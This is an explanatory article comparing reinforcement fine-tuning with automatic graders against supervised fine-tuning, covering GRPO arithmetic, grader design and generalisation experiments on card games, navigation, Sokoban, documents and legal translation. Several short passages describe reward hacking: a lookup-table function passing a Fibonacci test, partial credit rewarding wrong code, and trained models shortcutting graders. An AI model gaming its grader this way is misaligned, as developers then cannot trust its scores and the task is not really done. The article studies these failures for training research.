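# Reinforcement fine-tuning with automatic graders compared with supervised fine-tuning: generalisation, data cost and brittleness

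## The two training methods and what a grader does

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. This training alone does not make it a useful assistant, so developers fine-tune it, meaning they train it further to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code that runs. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model answers the prompts itself, a program called a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the grader checks correctness automatically, RFT is also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

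Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) better prepares a model for questions unlike those it trained on. A slogan from early 2025 was "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models both ways and found that whether the slogan holds depends on how much data SFT gets and which model wrote that data.

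### One question, two ways of learning from it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on fine-tuning, uses a small coding exercise in which the task is to write a Python function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The sequence starts with `fib(0) = 0` and `fib(1) = 1`, and each later number is the sum of the two before it.

SFT needs a written solution, from a person or from a stronger model. Suppose it is the short recursive one: if n is below 2, return n; otherwise return `fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)`. The prompt and this solution together make one demonstration. Training goes through the solution token by token, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token actually there, and adjusts the model so that this probability rises. In the notation of Hou and colleagues, lightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

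$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})\right]$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, X for the prompt and Y for the demonstrated answer, which has T tokens. Y_t is the token at position t, and Y_{<t} is everything in the answer before it. P_θ is the probability the model assigns, D_SFT is the set of demonstrations, and 𝔼 means the average over that set. Tokens the model considered less probable add more to the loss. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum covers only the answer, because the model doesn't need to learn to write the user's question.

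A loop that builds the sequence up from the bottom would be as correct as the demonstration's recursive function and far faster for large n, but the SFT loss does not reward it. Probabilities at each position must sum to one, so wherever the two solutions' tokens differ, raising the probability of the demonstration's token takes probability away from the loop's.

RFT drops the written solution and asks for a test instead. Lambert's test has three checks: `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1, `fib(10)` is 55. The model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, and the grader runs each of them. An attempt that passes all three checks earns a reward of 1, any other earns 0. The recursive function and the loop both get 1. The quantity to maximise is

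$$J_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_\theta(Y\mid X)}{P_{\text{ref}}(Y\mid X)}\right], \qquad X\sim D_{\text{RFT}},\; Y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid X)$$

D_RFT contains prompts and whatever the grader needs, but no solutions to imitate. The main difference from SFT is that the answer Y is sampled from the current version of the model being trained, written Y ~ P_θ(·|X). r(X,Y) is the reward. P_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before RFT. The second average is the KL divergence, which measures how far the current model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward.

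A test suite's result cannot be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters θ. Reinforcement fine-tuning instead uses the standard identity that the gradient of the average reward equals the average product of the reward and the gradient of log P_θ(Y|X). Training therefore only needs to sample answers from the model, score them, and increase the log-probability of each in proportion to its score.

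Both methods, then, push on the same thing, the log-probabilities of tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes this explicit by writing several training methods as one formula with two slots, for where the answers come from and what weight each token gets. In SFT the answers come from a fixed dataset and every token has weight 1. In reinforcement learning they come from the model itself, and the weight depends on the reward and may be negative. (Readers of that report should know that its "RFT" means something else: generating many answers, keeping those that pass, and running SFT on them.)

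### One training step, worked through

DeepSeekMath also introduced GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind many of the experiments that compare SFT with RFT. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that acts. Raw rewards make poor weights, since a reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. An older algorithm, PPO, therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well an answer should do. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt:

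$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the mean reward of the G rollouts in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. A_i is the advantage, which becomes the rollout's weight.

If two of eight attempts at the Fibonacci function pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two passes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this is true of any group and notes that raising one rollout's advantage lowers others.

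Every token of a passing solution receives the same +1.73, including those in a pointless comment or an unused variable. The grader returned one number for the whole attempt and did not identify which lines made it pass.

The full objective wraps these advantages in two safeguards. Token t of rollout i contributes

$$S_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \bar{w}_{i,t}\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

Training maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over the prompts. The ratio w_{i,t} is the probability that the model now gives to token t, divided by the probability it gave when it sampled that token, so it starts at 1 and changes during training. The barred w̄_{i,t} is the same ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good token has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, making it even more likely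 brings no further gain until the model samples new rollouts. KL is again the divergence from the reference model, weighted by β. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question, set β to 0.04 and made a single update per batch. With one update the ratio is always 1, and Lambert observes that clipping has no effect in such runs, which are common.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, a passing rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. A single pass among eight rollouts therefore gets √7, or +2.65. The rarer a success is, the more strongly it is reinforced, which is useful if it was a real solution but harmful if it was a fluke. There is no settled view on what to do about this. One variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Lambert's reservation is that this also gives less weight to hard questions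 that only one or two rollouts got right, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean (1 or 0), so every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations then set the advantages to zero, and the attempts have no effect on the model except through the KL term.

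How often this happens depends on p, the model's chance of solving the question in one attempt. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts is uniform as p^G + (1−p)^G. At p = 0.02, a group of 8 contains at least one success about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15), and a group of 64 does about 73% of the time. At p = 0.5, a group of 8 is almost always mixed. At p = 0, no group of any size contains a success.

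Larger groups are less efficient than those percentages suggest. On average, 64 rollouts on one hard question yield 0.73 useful groups, while eight rollouts on each of eight equally hard questions yield about 1.2. Large groups make sense when a particular question matters or when questions are scarce. The Thompson-sampling paper reports finding no earlier comparison of question-selection methods that traded off the number of prompts against the number of rollouts per prompt, and its experiments indicate that this tradeoff can change which method looks better.

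Uniform groups are common in practice. *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained models on multi-step tasks, found that about 40% of the training batch had zero advantage. With early stopping of unpromising groups, the share was about 28%. Because the loss averages over the whole batch, zero-advantage rollouts also shrink the update. If they make up half the batch, the gradient is half what it would be without them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of questions with no correct rollout and the model's performance. Some correlation is expected, since a weaker checkpoint will fail more questions outright.

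Three papers describe remedies. *Olmo 3* (2025) discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a reference solution. This works on many questions the model otherwise could not solve, but it requires the written solutions that RFT was supposed to do without. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a pass always counts +1 and a failure always −1. A group of eight failures then does teach the model something, because lowering the probability of the failed attempts shifts some of it to correct ones, provided p is above zero. The rule that uniform groups teach nothing is therefore specific to standard GRPO, which uses the group mean, but the rule about p = 0 is much harder to avoid.

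### Kinds of grader

So far we have treated the grader as a function that returns a number. OpenAI's developer guide *Graders* describes several ways to produce scores between 0 and 1, with partial credit allowed. The word "program" can be used loosely here, but strictly it means fixed code that always gives the same answer the same score, without using a language model to judge it.

| Kind of grader | How it scores an answer | Example | Program in the strict sense? |
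|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the final answer with a stored one | 77, for the sum of the primes below 20 | Yes |
| Numerical tolerance | Accepts a number close enough to the reference | 3.14 for π, to within 0.01 | Yes |
| Unit test | Runs submitted code on inputs with known outputs | `fib(10)` must return 55 | Yes |
| Fact check | Compares statements with a database or document | The capital of a country | Yes for a plain lookup; no if a model judges free text |
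| Model with a rubric | A language model assigns a score by written criteria | 0.75 for "mostly correct", with small omissions | No |

Even an exact-match grader has to extract the answer from the model's output before comparing it. In mathematics, the model usually puts its final answer in a marked box, and a simple pattern search pulls it out, whatever reasoning came before.

A strict grader also does not necessarily measure what matters. OpenAI's list includes text-similarity graders, most of which are ordinary code. The guide's sample compares the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair" with the answer "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear". The answer earns partial credit because the two strings share many letters, even though they make different claims.

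Developers often combine graders. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the main guide to the method, gives the example of a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model must return a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string check scores the label, and a second language model, given the policy and a five-step rubric, scores the explanation. The final grade is the average of the two scores. A correct label with an explanation scored at 0.75 therefore gets 0.875. A correct label with a completely false explanation still gets 0.5, which a developer might reasonably find too generous.

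*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the absence of "reward model error" as the main advantage of checkable rewards, because a deterministic check has no learned judge to fool. This advantage is real, but any check has limited coverage. For example, a function that returns 0, 1 and 55 from a lookup table passes the whole Fibonacci test. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the grader was meant to check.

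### When a task is trainable with a grader

OpenAI wrote its guide for a service it is now winding down, but the guide's conditions apply well beyond that service because most follow from the arithmetic of groups.

Qualified experts should agree on the answer. If experts working carefully and independently, with the same instructions and information as the model, reach different conclusions, the task is too ambiguous. A grader that accepts only one of their answers then rewards the model for agreeing with whoever wrote it. Disagreement also harms SFT, because the demonstrations will contradict one another.

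The model must already succeed sometimes, because according to the guide, RFT cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate (the p = 0 case above). In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a demonstration can raise the probability of a solution that the model would never have found through its own attempts.

GRPO also needs scores to vary among answers to the same question, which a developer can check only by sampling each question several times. OpenAI advises developers to measure the model before training and says that an average score strictly between the minimum and the maximum gives enough to work with, but such an average doesn't guarantee this variation. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half averages 50%, even though all its answers to any one question get the same score.

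Finally, the task should not reward guessing. If a model picks blindly on a multiple-choice question with four options, two of its eight rollouts pass on average. This is the group worked through above, so two arbitrary chains of thought (the reasoning written out before the final answer) each receive +1.73. The guide suggests using more answer classes or open-ended answers. The security example has only three labels, so a blind guess gets the label's half of the score a third of the time, and discouraging guesses depends mostly on the scored explanation.

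OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* also recommends graders that give a smooth score rather than a pass/fail one. With partial credit, the answers in a group can receive different scores even if none fully succeeds, so the group can still provide a training signal. But partial credit can also reward wrong answers. Suppose the Fibonacci grader gave a third of a point for each check. A function that just returns n would pass `fib(0)` and `fib(1)` and earn 0.67 without computing the Fibonacci sequence.

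### Four things called generalisation, and forgetting

When a model has been fine-tuned by either method on short Python exercises like this one, people who ask whether it "generalises" may mean any of four things.

- **New questions of the same type:** the model gets an exercise it has not seen, say computing a factorial. This is the ordinary held-out test, and its questions are in-distribution.
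- **Changed rules or wording:** the sequence now starts from 1 and 2, or the prompt asks for the answer in a different format. The skill is the same, but a memorised solution now fails.
- **Harder questions:** the task needs several interacting functions, or has to handle a very large n within a second.
- **Other subjects:** the model faces a chemistry problem or a planning puzzle, with no Python in sight.

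All but the first are out-of-distribution, though papers apply that label to tests that differ from the training data by very different amounts. *DeepSeekMath* trained with reinforcement learning on questions from two mathematics benchmarks and counted every other test as out of domain, including other mathematics tests. Hou and colleagues also train on mathematics, but their out-of-domain tests cover science, action planning and multilingual reasoning. A method could therefore do well by one paper's standard and badly by the other's.

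Forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before training. Researchers measure it by comparing the trained model with its starting model on tasks the starting model could already do. DeepSeekMath contains an unusually clear example, although it comes from continued training on raw text, not from fine-tuning. The researchers trained a small model on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. During the mathematics stage, its scores on two coding benchmarks fell, from 25.0% to 12.2% on HumanEval and from 40.0% to 17.0% on MBPP. Over the same stage, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, to 36.2%. The average of the three scores fell from 30.0% to 21.8%, so reporting only the average would have shown the loss in coding but hidden the gain on MMLU. When the researchers instead mixed code and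 mathematics in a single stage, the model kept its coding ability, scoring 29.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP.

### SFT first, RFT after

Most current models go through SFT and then RFT, often with other stages before, between or after them. Olmo 3 went from SFT on about 2.3 million examples to training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then to reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) starts with SFT, continues with RLVR and then learns from several specialised teacher models. This order makes sense given the p = 0 problem, because demonstrations can raise the success rate above zero and give the grader something to reward. The Olmo 3 team also found that further SFT on reasoning written by another strong model made their SFT model worse, while the later stages improved it on most benchmarks.

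## The card game and street navigation experiment: when the rules change after training

The slogan about memorising and generalising comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model on two games, changed one rule in each, and measured how well the model then played. This tests one of the four kinds of generalisation above, the one where the rules or wording change.

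### Two games and their rule changes

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. A solver ensures that every hand has a solution. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. The prompt always states which rule applies, so the model never has to guess it.

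Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) later reran the experiment. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, their paper, works through the hand ace, 3, king, 6 under both rules. With the king at 10, a solution is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. With the king at 13, the same formula gives 33, and the model needs a different one, such as (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24. The model must also write out the four card values before the formula, so it can fail by reading the king as 10 or by getting the arithmetic wrong.

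The grader gives 5 points for a correct equation. It takes away 1 point for a legal equation that does not equal 24, 2 for an equation containing a number that is not in the hand, and 3 for any other illegal equation. If the model answers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which makes 34, the grader also returns a line of text saying that the formula is incorrect. The failed answer and this text then go into the prompt, and the model tries again, with up to five attempts in all.

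The second game uses V-IRL, a navigation environment built from real street views. The model follows written directions through a city, and at each step it goes forward, turns or stops. In training it names turns by compass direction, but in the test it can only use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The directions usually contain both vocabularies. For example, the correct answer to "turn left to face east" is "east" in training and "left" in the test. A correct step earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the model gets two attempts.

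Both tasks come in a text version and an image version, in which the model has to recognise the cards or landmarks itself. Chu and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and gave it enough SFT to answer in the required format. They then trained two copies of the resulting model, one with more SFT on expert answers and one with RFT, using PPO. They gave each copy the same estimated amount of computing.

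### What happened when the rules changed

| Game | Change in the test | Shared start | After more SFT | After RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Left/right, not compass | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Left/right, not compass | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
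| Cards, images | Red suits, not black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, images | New routes in nine cities, not only New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card scores are the percentage of hands solved within the allowed attempts. The left/right scores are measured per step. In every row, RFT raised the score and more SFT lowered it.

The sharpest drop after SFT was in text navigation, from 80.8% to 1.3%. The starting checkpoint could already use the new vocabulary, so SFT removed an ability the model had. Chu and colleagues give an example of this kind of failure from the image version. The instruction is to turn right to face northwest, and the model answers "northwest" although the prompt permits only the left/right words. An episode ends when the model runs out of attempts, and the routes printed in the paper all start with a turn. A model that kept using compass words would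 therefore rarely reach the "forward" steps, which are the same under both rules. That would explain how this one error could bring the score close to zero. It also makes the result look more like a failure to follow the prompt than a loss of spatial reasoning.

Single-step accuracy can also overstate how well a model navigates. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would finish a ten-step route 43% of the time, and one with 45.0% accuracy would finish about one route in 3,000. In the image version with left/right words, models trained with either method completed at most 1% of routes.

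The nine-city test has only 18 routes, two in each city. New York is one of the nine, but its two test routes were not used in training. The scores match 3 completed routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RFT. The decline under SFT is thus a single route, while the gain under RFT is a substantial 11 routes. The RFT score also beat the benchmark's previous best result of 44.0%.

The image version of the card game is a less fair comparison, because SFT performed poorly there even under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT configurations, with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, and none showed an upward trend beyond 30%. They also report that RFT improved the model's card recognition, while SFT worsened it. They attribute the improvement to the outcome-based reward, but their grader subtracted a further 1.5 points whenever the model misread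 the cards, so part of that reward targeted recognition directly.

### How large the gain on cards was

The RFT gain in the text card game, from 11.5% to 15.0%, is small and could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues tested on 234 hands. On a test of that size, the two scores would be 27 and 35 solved hands, each with a standard error of a little over 2 percentage points. The SFT result, a fall from 27 hands to 8, is much harder to attribute to chance.

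The gain also depended on how many attempts the model was allowed. Chu and colleagues repeated the RFT run with different limits, keeping the computing budget fixed. The score under the changed rules rose by 5.99 points with ten attempts, 2.99 with five, 2.15 with three, and 0.48 (about one hand in 234) with one.

Most RFT on mathematics questions allows only one attempt, and with one attempt the card game offers almost no evidence that RFT improves play under a new rule. More attempts give the model corrections to learn from, but also more chances to succeed, since a hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The experiment does not separate these two effects. It gives stronger evidence that SFT does more harm than RFT. RFT left the changed-rule score roughly unchanged or slightly higher, while further SFT cut it by more than two thirds.

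### Whether the two methods received the same information

Each SFT example paired one prompt with an expert's correct answer. RFT used conversations that contained the model's own mistakes and the grader's replies. The test also allowed retries, so only the RFT model had trained in the test's format. Chu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by running SFT on card-game examples whose prompts contained errors and grader messages. The score under changed rules still fell, and they concluded that the memorisation comes from SFT itself, not from its data.

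The check doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because they varied only one property of the data. Every SFT prompt still stated the same face-card rule, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), another rerun of the card game, attributes much of the failure to such fixed prompts. SFT also had fewer correct answers to learn from, because a demonstration shows one formula for a hand, while the grader accepts any formula that works. Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalises much better when it gets as many correct answers as RFT.

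Extra correct answers can't fully explain the gap between the methods, because the gap was widest in navigation, where a step counts as correct only if it matches the expert's action. The grader there adds no information that the demonstrations don't already contain.

In the card game, matching the two methods on computing meant that the SFT continuation trained on roughly three times as many tokens as RFT. By the paper's estimate, training on one token takes 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and processing one token while generating rollouts takes 2N. RFT processed about six tokens in generation for each one it trained on, so each trained token took about 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N operations, three times as many as in SFT. The extra training would favour SFT if more of it always helped, but if long SFT damages the model, it would add to the damage.

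### Where SFT stops and where RFT can start

Jin and colleagues tracked the changed-rule score throughout SFT of the same Llama model and found that it rose before it fell, peaking at checkpoint 140 of 1,100. After that, accuracy under the training rule kept improving and the loss on held-out training-rule hands kept falling, so the usual signs of overfitting never appeared.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier draft from the same group (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives the exact scores. Llama solved 41 of 234 hands (17.52%) early in SFT, 21 (8.97%) by the end of SFT, and 36 (15.38%) after RFT. For a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the three scores were 19.67%, 17.09% and 19.66%. In both models, RFT mostly restored performance lost during SFT. Comparing only the last two scores would hide that loss and suggest that RFT generalises and SFT doesn't. Jin and colleagues found the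 same order of scores on the navigation task, a matrix task, and a set of general benchmarks covering other subjects.

The researchers chose the early SFT checkpoint by its score under the changed rules, which a developer who doesn't know how the rules will change cannot do. Picking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates how well that checkpoint performs, and the difference between 41 hands and 36 is within the noise. The rerun therefore shows that the size of RFT's advantage in the original experiment depended on where SFT stopped, but it does not establish that early SFT beats RFT.

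The rerun also shows how SFT fails. After about 50 checkpoints, the Llama model made more and more mistakes in converting face cards to their new values, because the old rule was overriding the instruction in the prompt. Its arithmetic still kept improving for a while, and on hands where it read the king as 13, it became more likely to find a correct formula.

RFT needs a usable checkpoint to start from, and Chu and colleagues found that it can fail after too little SFT or too much. When they skipped SFT altogether, every RFT run on the card game failed. The untrained model wrote long, unstructured replies. In one, it began a Python program to search all combinations of the cards and ran out of space before giving an answer. No reply earned a reward, which is in effect the p = 0 case described earlier. Chu and colleagues don't claim that this holds for every model, since DeepSeek had succeeded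 with RFT alone on a different one.

At the other extreme, they started RFT from a navigation checkpoint that SFT had overfitted so badly that fewer than 1% of its steps were correct under the left/right rule. RFT did not restore its ability to follow that rule. One reason is that RFT also trained under the compass rule, so a model could earn full reward by always answering in compass words without reading the list of permitted words.

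Jin and colleagues tried to find the usable range of checkpoints in between. For Llama on the card game, RFT recovered lost ability only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. They suggest this is because PPO needs a reasonable mix of successes and failures. With Qwen and GRPO, RFT raised the changed-rule score from every tested checkpoint between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it from every one between 1,200 and 1,600. Checkpoints 800 and 1,500 both scored 14.10% under the changed rule before RFT, which raised checkpoint 800 to 19.67% and lowered checkpoint 1,500 to 7.69%. Checkpoint 1,500 solved 61% of training-rule hands, well inside the range that had worked for Llama, so the 40–80% range does not reliably carry over from one model to another.

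### Medicine, documents and law

Card games with one altered rule are artificial, but several groups have compared the two methods on practical tasks. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. SFT and RFT did about equally well on new questions from the same source. On 818 health questions from a different benchmark, RFT was about 8 points better, a gap too large to be sampling noise. But the SFT demonstrations contained only answers, so the SFT model answered at once while the RFT model wrote a chain of thought first. The comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from the benefit of reasoning before answering. The RFT model also learned to state its answer at the start of its reasoning and justify it afterwards, and when the researchers penalised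 this, it learned other ways of giving the answer early.

A study of scanned documents comes closer to the navigation result. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) trained the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model on 1,000 images from ten classes, such as letters and budgets. They then tested it on six unseen classes, such as invoices and emails. When the prompt listed those six classes, the RFT model classified 78.65% of the images correctly and the SFT model 43.23%.

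They then showed the models images from the ten familiar classes, with a prompt that permitted only the six new ones. A model that follows the prompt should score 0%, because the true class is never on the list. The RFT model scored 9.82% and the SFT model 76.79%. As in navigation, SFT had taught the model a fixed set of answers that the prompt could no longer override. Running RFT after SFT lowered the score only to 54.46%, and some of that drop came from the model inventing classes such as "appendix".

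Jungo and Fischer's SFT model also answered without reasoning, but they partly tested how much this mattered. When they made the RFT model answer without reasoning, its score on the six new classes fell from 78.65% to 58.33%, still 15 points above SFT. Reasoning thus seems to explain a good part of the gap, though its share is uncertain because the RFT model often broke the answer format when it could not reason.

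Other results from the same study favour SFT. After training on all 16 classes with 1,600 images, SFT scored 85.62% on familiar documents and RFT 77.50%, though RFT was slightly ahead on more modern documents, 96.21% to 94.23%. When the researchers trained on images and tested on extracted text, SFT scored 60.62% and RFT 52.50%. When they trained on extracted text and tested on images, SFT scored 43.75% and RFT 25.00%. RFT training on the full set of classes was unstable, and the model sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning, which may partly explain its lower scores.

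An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Before Translation*, cite both studies in support of their own finding on Swiss legal translation. Jungo and Fischer are among the authors, so the document and translation results do not come from independent groups. The team trained three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on about 20,000 sentence pairs and tested them on 18,100. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the smallest model scored 77.05 before training, 76.47 after SFT on plain translations and 79.47 after RFT. The largest scored 82.49, 82.45 and 83.08. SFT on translations with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 did worse than plain SFT for all three models, so in this case adding a chain of thought did not help SFT match RFT.

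The test sentences came from the same collection as the training data, so this experiment measures in-distribution quality and gives little evidence about generalisation. The reward is also a weak measure of translation quality. It combined a format check with ChrF, which scores how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. When a legal expert graded 240 translations, the grades had a correlation of 0.05 with ChrF and 0.24 with COMET. RFT did improve COMET and the other measures it was not trained on, but the expert did not judge whether the RFT translations were better than the SFT ones.

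## The rerun with varied prompts and written-out reasoning

Chu and colleagues attributed the memorisation to SFT itself, but *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, by Lin, Sang and colleagues, attributes it to the fixed prompts. Because the face-card rule never changed in training, a model could fit its demonstrations perfectly without reading the rule. If this is the cause, SFT on prompts with varied rules should produce a model that follows new ones. Lin and colleagues tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

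### Two tasks, changed in two ways

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck. The researchers used a search algorithm to solve small puzzles (a 6 × 6 grid with one box) and turned each step into a demonstration, with the position and rules as the prompt and the algorithm's next move as the answer. This produced 3,981 demonstrations. For the card game, they drew 10,000 demonstrations from the 800,000 in the original experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each task. In the card game, unlike Chu and colleagues, they allowed only one answer per hand.

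Some of their tests change the instructions but not the difficulty. The four Sokoban moves become the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or arbitrary symbols, such as an asterisk for up and M for right. In the card game, the face cards all count as 5, or all count as 7. Other tests keep the instructions and make the task harder, with a 10 × 10 grid, a second box, card values from 14 to 19, or a fifth card.

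In Chu and colleagues' own test, the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. No number above 10 appears in the training hands, so the test introduces a new rule and unfamiliar numbers at the same time.

### Scoring by the old rules

After plain SFT, Qwen solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and none of those with renamed moves. The zero could mean that the model can no longer play when the moves are renamed, or that it plays as well as before but answers with the old names, which the game rejects.

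To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment. Suppose the player stands to the left of a box, and the target is just to the right of it. The prompt assigns 1 to up, 2 to down, 3 to left and 4 to right, so the correct reply is "4". In the ordinary test, the game accepts "4" and rejects "right". In the fake environment, the prompt gives the same new names, but the game accepts only the old words, so "right" pushes the box and "4" does nothing. A model that follows the prompt should fail there, and a model that ignores it should do about as well as it did in training.

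Qwen scored 0.93 in the fake environment and Llama 0.90, close to their ordinary scores of 0.98 and 0.92. Both could still play but were ignoring the new names. Llama did the same in the card game, where the fraction of hands it solved was 0 when scored by the stated values, 0.68 when scored by the old ones, and 0.71 on ordinary hands.

Ignoring the instruction can't be the main reason for the drop in Qwen's card score. The score fell from 0.61 on ordinary hands to about 0.24 when face cards counted as 5 or 7, but Qwen scored only 0.01 in the fake environment, so it was not simply playing by the old values.

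### Varied prompts, written reasoning, and both

Lin and colleagues' first fix was to vary the instructions. For each Sokoban demonstration, they drew four random words, used them as the names of the moves, and listed their meanings in the prompt. A model can fit such data only by using the list. In the card game, they mixed several rules, for example counting all face cards as 8, or counting the jack as 7, the queen as 8 and the king as 9.

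The scores on renamed moves rose from 0 to between 0.84 and 0.92 across both models, and the scores in the fake environment fell to 0. But varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. Qwen's score on a 10 × 10 grid with one box dropped from 0.64 to 0.53.

The second fix added a chain of thought to each demonstration. To produce these, Lin and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RFT, sampled 16 answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. The new demonstrations helped with most of the harder tests, but the models remained unreliable on renamed moves. The table gives success rates for some of the tests, with Qwen's first and Llama's second.

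| Test | Plain SFT | SFT, varied prompts | SFT, reasoning | SFT, both | RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as in training | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.43 |
| Sokoban, moves renamed as symbols | 0 / 0 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.10 |
| Sokoban, large grid and two boxes | 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.02 |
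| Cards, as in training | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Cards, face cards count 5 | 0.23 / 0 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Cards, face cards count 11, 12, 13 | 0.06 / 0 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Cards, five cards | 0 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.37 |

SFT with both varied prompts and written-out reasoning beat RFT in 27 of 28 comparisons across all the tests, including the ordinary ones. The exception is Llama on five-card hands, where RFT scored 0.37 and SFT 0.23.

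Varied prompts account for most of the improvement with renamed Sokoban moves, but they make almost no difference in the original card test (face cards at 11, 12 and 13), where written reasoning raises both models to 0.86. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the instruction-following failures that Chu and colleagues reported is therefore too strong for the card game. Varied prompts probably fail there because the numbers are unfamiliar. Plain SFT solved only 2% of hands containing a card from 14 to 19, although no rule had changed for those hands, so a model could read the new rule correctly and still fail to find the equation.

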